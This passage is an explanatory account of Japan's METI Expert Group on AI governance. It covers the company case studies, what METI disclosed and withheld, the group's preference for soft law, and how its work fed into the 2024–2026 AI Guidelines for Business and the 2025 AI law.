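In the June 2020 debate on whether to divide guidance by use, one participant mentioned failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a part can fail and the effects of each failure. But the risk of an AI component depends on the product around it, because a manufacturer can add a separate monitoring system or a human check if machine learning alone is not safe enough. METI's minutes therefore include the idea of setting a higher level of safety for the whole product than for the component.

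The group never settled on a way to classify AI systems by risk. In July 2021, when the guidelines were almost finished, the question of how far to follow the European proposal's classification still needed further study.

### What the companies reported

The purpose of the company talks changed as the guidelines went from draft to finished text. When Maruyama described Panasonic's work in July 2021, members were commenting on a draft and could still use a company's experience to improve it. The November guests talked about their experience in one field, using AI on personnel data. METI's agenda gives the title of the DataRobot talk as the current state of personnel data analysis and "expectations" of the guidelines.

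That meeting produced some of the most specific exchanges in the minutes. Asked about sex bias, DataRobot's speaker said that deleting sex from the data is not enough, because most people with doctorates in Japan are men and a model can infer sex from the degree. The company replaced "doctorate" with the broader category "four-year university graduate" and accepted some loss of accuracy. The speaker wanted guidance with about three grades, to separate biases that companies must remove from choices they can make themselves. Preferring nearby applicants to save on travel costs was a borderline case.

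The speaker from the HR association said that the need for human involvement depends on whether employees have a choice. In the speaker's view, a system that recommends training needs little human involvement if its logic has been explained to the employee and the employee can ignore the advice, but people should be involved as much as possible in decisions on hiring and transfers.

At the January 2022 meeting that discussed version 1.1, the online marketplace company Mercari spoke about measures it was still considering. From then on, the talks were mainly about running a system of governance. Fujitsu had placed its AI ethics office directly under the president and set up a committee of outsiders to assess its work, with the president attending. It kept the committee independent of the board because a formal advisory body to the board would have come under company-law rules that had little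 to do with AI. Asked what start-ups should do, Fujitsu's speaker advised them to begin with something small and did not present the company's arrangements as the only right answer.

NEC provided the first case for the evaluation of the guidelines, in December 2022. Daisuke Tokushima's slides, *NECのAIガバナンスの取り組み* (2022), describe a dedicated unit and risk checks when NEC proposes, develops and operates a system. NEC found it harder to judge whether to go ahead with a system that would benefit society but still had some human rights problem, and was unsure whether a company should make that decision at all.

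METI's agenda for February 2023 listed Panasonic and Citadel AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems. These tools compare a model's inputs and outputs without examining its internal workings, so they can cover many types of model. According to METI's minutes, Citadel's speaker said that laws and standards often don't make clear which tests a company should run or how thoroughly, and that a person still has to judge the results. Fujitsu returned in March and said that it sometimes halted development over a legal or ethical problem. The head of its AI ethics department also held a post in the legal department.

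These cases gave the members realistic material, but they are weak evidence that the guidelines worked. NEC created its unit in October 2018, and Fujitsu had been at work for more than three years by March 2022, so both had started before the guidelines existed. They were also large companies already active in the field. METI's summary of a 2022 summit of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, shows that NEC and Fujitsu employees had appeared with a METI official on a panel about AI governance. To judge the guidelines, the group would have needed to hear from companies that had begun because of them, or had read them and given up.

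### What METI published and what it withheld

A one-page paper for the meeting of 11 May 2021, marked as a draft, sets out METI's rule on disclosure. In principle, the secretariat would publish unsigned minutes within a week of each meeting, along with the meeting papers. METI made an exception for unfinished documents such as draft guidelines, relying on a provision of the law on access to government information. The provision covers deliberations whose release could unduly harm frank discussion or neutral decision-making, confuse the public, or give someone an unfair advantage or disadvantage.

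Under this exception, METI marked 17 of the 36 numbered papers on its agendas from July 2021 to March 2023 as unpublished. According to METI's agenda for the 6 July 2021 meeting, it withheld seven of the eight papers, all but the list of members. It withheld five of six in January 2022 and none in February 2023, when the group had no draft to discuss.

Withholding a draft for a few days does limited harm when the final text is about to appear. But without the 6 July draft to compare with the final text, outsiders cannot tell which sentences METI changed because of the members' comments, or whether it changed any.

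Besides draft guidelines, the withheld papers include Mercari's slides, a survey of American policy and, according to METI's agenda for March 2022, the talk on Singapore. METI gives no reasons in the agendas, though a company may well speak more openly if its slides stay private. METI also withheld its papers on future tasks from July 2021 and March 2022, and its agenda for the final meeting marks a paper of opinions on future direction as unpublished. These papers on future work would probably best show how seriously officials took the proposals on incentives.

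The minutes are summaries arranged by topic, so they do not show how many people shared a view or whether anyone objected. Readers can identify guests' answers from the headings, and later minutes label some replies as the secretariat's. The minutes do not name the members who spoke, so a reader cannot tell whether the call for a legal minimum came from a lawyer, a consumer representative or a company.

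The public record of the company talks is uneven. The July 2021 minutes do not mention Panasonic's presentation, and the January 2022 minutes report only that Mercari explained its plans and took questions. The February 2023 minutes omit Panasonic again, but this time METI published the slides. The slides set out Panasonic's AI ethics principles, including a commitment to keep assessing the effects of AI products after they reach customers. Members' questions to Panasonic are not public for either meeting.

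## What became of the group and its work?

The group wrote one report in two versions and advised METI on one set of guidelines. METI published the interim report, *AI Governance in Japan* version 1.0, on 15 January 2021 and version 1.1 on 9 July. Version 1.1 updated the survey of foreign rules to cover the AI regulation that the European Commission had proposed in April, but kept the report's structure, including the headings for future issues.

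METI issued the Governance Guidelines on the same day as version 1.1 of the report. In slides from September 2022, METI still presented the report, the guidelines and its part in the Global Partnership on AI as its work on AI governance.

### What did the group recommend?

In version 1.1, the group concluded that Japan should govern AI mainly through soft law, "at least at this moment" and except in some specific areas. It separately considered guidelines, standards, cross-sector law and rules for particular uses.

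The group's main recommendation was a non-binding guideline on how companies should manage AI. The group thought existing guidance was hard to use because it usually listed points to consider under each principle, and companies are not organised by principle. Inexperienced companies might also feel obliged to act on every item, even if the drafters had not meant the list as a checklist. Existing guidance gave little help in judging the size of a risk, so a company might worry about more risks than it needed to and give up on AI.

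The group therefore wanted a guideline that would help each company assess its own risks and respond in proportion. A small company's response would necessarily differ from a large one's. The group also intended the guideline as a benchmark for companies buying AI from each other. According to METI's English text, customers sometimes asked developers to guarantee or quantify the quality of an AI system, which is difficult when nobody can see how the system reaches its results. The group hoped that evidence of good management could give customers some of the trust they lacked.

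The group was less clear about who would check that evidence. In one passage, it wanted the government to evaluate objectively whether companies satisfied the guideline, so that the public would trust those that did. In another, it suggested that the government only "loosely grasp" how companies were using the guideline, for example through a survey. A survey can show how many companies use a guideline, but a customer deciding whether to trust a supplier needs information about that supplier.

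The group's advice on standards was mostly about negotiation. It wanted the Japanese committee that takes part in SC 42 to work closely with the government so that Japan's proposals would be included in the final standards. The committee already chaired some SC 42 discussions and had good relations with Europe's standards bodies.

The group considered a binding cross-sector law unnecessary for the time being. If one were debated in future, it said legislators should weigh benefits as well as risks, allow for the possibility that better technology will remove a risk, and regulate uses of AI instead of techniques. It gave the example of face recognition. People who unlock a phone with their face generally know that AI is involved and can stop using it if it works badly. People walking past cameras throughout a city have no such choice, and the group thought this use might need operational guidelines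 even when the purpose was to prevent crime.

For particular uses, the group preferred to leave rule-making to the authorities already responsible for each industry. Regulators of cars and healthcare had developed their ideas of safety over many years, and the group saw no reason to discard these because a product now contained AI. So it never proposed exempting AI from binding rules, and a medical device containing AI would still have to meet medical device law.

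The group left five issues open:

- how to give companies an incentive to use the guideline;
- what guidance the government needed for its own use of AI;
- how to keep Japan's approach compatible with those of other countries;
- how to coordinate policy with technical standards;
- how to monitor and enforce the rules.

In its discussion of enforcement, the group raised the problem of compensation. Japanese tort law generally requires negligence, so people harmed by an AI system may get nothing if it is unclear who was negligent. The Product Liability Act makes the victim's case easier to prove but does not cover every situation, and a small provider may not have the money to pay. The group did not decide whether the problem called for one rule for all AI or separate rules for each sector.

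### Are voluntary rules enough?

The group was concerned about trade secrets as well as the slowness of detailed law. It thought it better to encourage companies to explain themselves than to make them hand over source code. BSA (2023), a software industry association whose members would have borne much of the cost of binding rules, praised the Governance Guidelines for supporting voluntary efforts by industry.

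Like Japan, some other governments favoured soft law at the time. In version 1.0, METI cited an October 2020 paper in which 14 EU member states, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, urged the EU to look to soft-law solutions.

The industry opinions that the group cited against a cross-sector law were more mixed than its conclusion suggests. Many of the companies and associations that wrote to the European Commission accepted the idea of regulating high-risk uses if the law defined them carefully. Rules on remote biometric identification got a generally favourable response. Nobody supported binding rules for every use of AI. The comments are therefore good evidence against a very broad law but poor evidence against one limited to high-risk systems, which the Commission later proposed.

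The consumer surveys in the report also raise doubts about the voluntary approach. In a 2017 survey by Fujitsu Research Institute, the most common response about robots and AI was that people had no specific image of them yet. The European consumer organisation BEUC found that 21% of consumers had not heard of AI or did not understand what it was used for, and 43% felt they were not getting enough information. People worried about damage from system errors but had fairly high hopes for AI in healthcare and translation.

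The group conceded that the government's handbook on using AI would not be enough, because consumers depend on companies to tell them how those companies use AI. It gave this as a reason for having a guideline. But only willing companies follow a voluntary guideline. Consumers who don't know that a company is using AI can hardly switch to a competitor over it, so the market puts the least pressure on companies that aren't open about their use.

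Some of the foreign opinions the group reviewed went further. BEUC objected that the Commission's early plan, which divided AI into high-risk systems and everything else, would cover too few systems to be effective. The University of Vienna, the University of Freiburg and the European Law Institute distinguished physical harm from social harm. They thought legislators could extend existing product law to cover injuries and property damage, but that discrimination, manipulation and exploitation required new legislation. This is a problem for the group's reliance on sector regulators, which have traditionally focused on physical safety in fields like cars and medical devices. No comparable regulator has decades of experience testing software that screens job applicants.

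Hiroyuki Sanbe, a lawyer at Atsumi & Sakai, made a different objection in *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*, slides for a business association's study meeting on 24 February 2023. He argued that the EU, the United States and Canada had all produced AI bills, and that the EU and the United States had similar bills and were coordinating. Some people in Japan had urged the EU to adopt soft law but had not urged the United States to do the same. Sanbe asked whether Japan would join the major democracies, which were moving in the same direction, or go its own way.

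The Expert Group held its last meeting five days later. Officials gave members a survey of foreign policy in which METI's secretariat reported a similar criticism of the American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Some experts thought the Blueprint would have little effect on AI developers because it was not legally binding.

Sanbe was right about Europe, which adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the United States did not follow. The law-firm network One Asia Lawyers (2026) reports in *日本のAI法制* that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and that its new administration withdrew the previous president's executive order on AI in January 2025. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, but in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with one based on transparency and disclosure. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, although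 its transparency duties began to apply in August 2026. Japan therefore had no common approach to join. This answers the worry about isolation, but not the worry that voluntary rules leave consumers poorly protected.

### The merger of the guidelines

ChatGPT had been public for about three months by the time of the group's last meeting. The government then set up an AI Strategy Council of eight outside experts, none of them from METI's group. On 26 May 2023 the council published *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a provisional list of issues raised mainly by generative AI. It covered leaks of confidential information, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, cheating in schools, copyright and unemployment.

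The council saw a need to consider revising the existing guidelines, and a footnote gave METI's Governance Guidelines and the communications ministry's AI Utilization Guidelines as examples. METI's covered businesses that developed and operated AI systems, while the communications ministry's covered those that provided AI services or used AI in their work, so a company that did all of these had to read both. The council proposed sorting risks by developer, service provider and user, and the later joint guidelines are organized around the same three roles. The council also told the government to study certification and audits by third parties, and not to treat hard law and soft law as an either-or choice.

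METI and the communications ministry issued the joint AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. These drew on the communications ministry's guidelines on AI development (2017) and AI utilisation (2019) and on METI's Governance Guidelines, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (2024) by Yusuke Iino, a METI official who had served in the Expert Group's secretariat.

| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2021 | *AI Governance in Japan* version 1.0 |
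| 9 July 2021 | *AI Governance in Japan* version 1.1; Governance Guidelines version 1.0 |
| January 2022 | Governance Guidelines version 1.1 |
| April 2024 | AI Guidelines for Business version 1.0 |
| March 2025 | AI Guidelines for Business version 1.1 |
| 31 March 2026 | AI Guidelines for Business version 1.2 |

Each ministry consults its own experts. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, its AI governance study group does most of the ministry's share of the work, and a parent council approves the changes. METI set up a new panel, the AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 (study group on the AI Guidelines for Business), again chaired by Watanabe.

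### How much of the group carried over?

Eight of the new study group's 16 members on IPA's March 2026 roster had sat on the Expert Group: Watanabe, Ikegai, Saito, Seo, Chujo, Fukuoka, Furuya and Masuda. An earlier, undated METI roster of 18 members included all of them except Seo. Ikegai and Fukuoka also joined the government's AI strategy panel in September 2025.

Both consumer representatives kept a seat in the new group, but the members from NTT Data, Panasonic, Microsoft Japan and Tokio Marine did not. The new group also has people from IBM Japan, Fujitsu and the AI developer Preferred Networks. Fujitsu had only been a guest at the Expert Group. The Consumer Affairs Agency was listed as an observer on the earlier roster but is not on the March 2026 one.

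The new study group had a working group of 11 people, eight of whom METI listed as lawyers. Saito, Fukuoka and Miyamura had been members of the Expert Group. At first, METI's Information Economy Division ran the new secretariat too, this time with Boston Consulting Group. By 2026 another METI office had taken over, together with PwC Consulting and the AI Safety Institute at IPA.

It is unclear whether METI formally closed the Expert Group. The Expert Group does not appear in the new study group's rosters or agendas. In October 2023, 上河辺 gave a start and an end date for the Architecture Group but only a start date for the Expert Group. A study group is not a standing organisation, so METI may simply have stopped calling meetings.

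### The 2026 update

The new study group met on 10 February and 5 March 2026 to discuss version 1.2 of the joint guidelines. METI's minutes record members' comments at both meetings but no formal decisions. The March meeting was open to the public, and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 第9回 議事次第* (2026) lists the draft text among the meeting papers, whereas the Expert Group had usually kept its drafts private.

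The ministries wanted the update mainly because of AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little human involvement, and physical AI, which acts through machines such as robots. In February, members disagreed about how much detail the update should include. Some wanted to add specific precautions, such as giving an agent as few permissions as possible. Others thought it was too early to fix definitions, and one preferred to wait for the OECD's. According to METI's minutes, a member expected companies to find it harder to answer consumers' questions because they could not explain why an agent had produced a given result.

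By March, members were asking for more precision about human oversight. One warned against giving companies the impression that putting a person in the process is enough to deal with a risk, since this sometimes does nothing to reduce the risk.

Many of the other comments concerned problems the Expert Group had known well. The guidelines had become so long and difficult that members doubted ordinary business users could read them, and officials had drafted a shorter usage guide. One member thought people in charge of AI products would still not know what to do after reading the guide. Another had discussed with companies how to use the guidelines when one firm orders AI from another, and METI's minutes record that they reached no clear conclusion. In 2021, the Expert Group had hoped its own guideline would be useful in this situation.

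The two ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, as Kitahama's *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) reported. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) described it as a "living document" that the ministries keep updating. Version 1.2 was still the latest version in August.

### The guidelines and the 2025 AI law

Japan passed an AI law on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The Expert Group had thought a cross-sector law unnecessary, but this one contains very little of what the group had opposed. According to One Asia Lawyers, only one of its 28 articles is really addressed to companies, and the law has no penalties. That article, Article 7, asks businesses to try to use AI actively and requires them to cooperate with government measures. It applies even to a company that only uses generative AI in its office work.

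The government can put some pressure on companies. Article 16 directs it to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and to respond with guidance or advice. Press reports suggest it might name the companies in some cases. The lower house committee that examined the bill also asked the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if existing laws and guidelines could not handle a new danger.

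Article 13 requires the government to prepare a guideline consistent with international norms, which it did on 19 December 2025. The guideline is non-binding, starts from the 2019 Social Principles and refers to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management. The AI Guidelines for Business provide more practical detail. In 2021 the Expert Group had similarly put principles at the top and a practical, voluntary guideline below them. The main addition since then is a statute that requires the government to issue guidance and look into harm.

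Members of the new study group disagreed somewhat about what this means for the joint guidelines. In February, one called them a cross-sector guideline based on the law. In March, another noted that the Article 13 text does not name them and only tells businesses to use "various guidelines". That member still thought the joint guidelines had gained a kind of indirect legal backing, and suggested that a future version 2.0 could show how they correspond to the Article 13 text.

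METI also returned to the question of compensation on 9 April 2026, when it published a handbook on civil liability for harm involving AI. The handbook distinguishes systems that assist a person's judgement from systems that people rely on or that replace them. It interprets existing law without changing it, so it may clarify who is liable but cannot help a victim whose claim the law does not cover.

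The legal framework may change again soon. On 14 July 2026, in its second basic plan on AI, the Cabinet promised to keep reviewing the rules, including the AI law. It expects to revise the plan every year for the time being.
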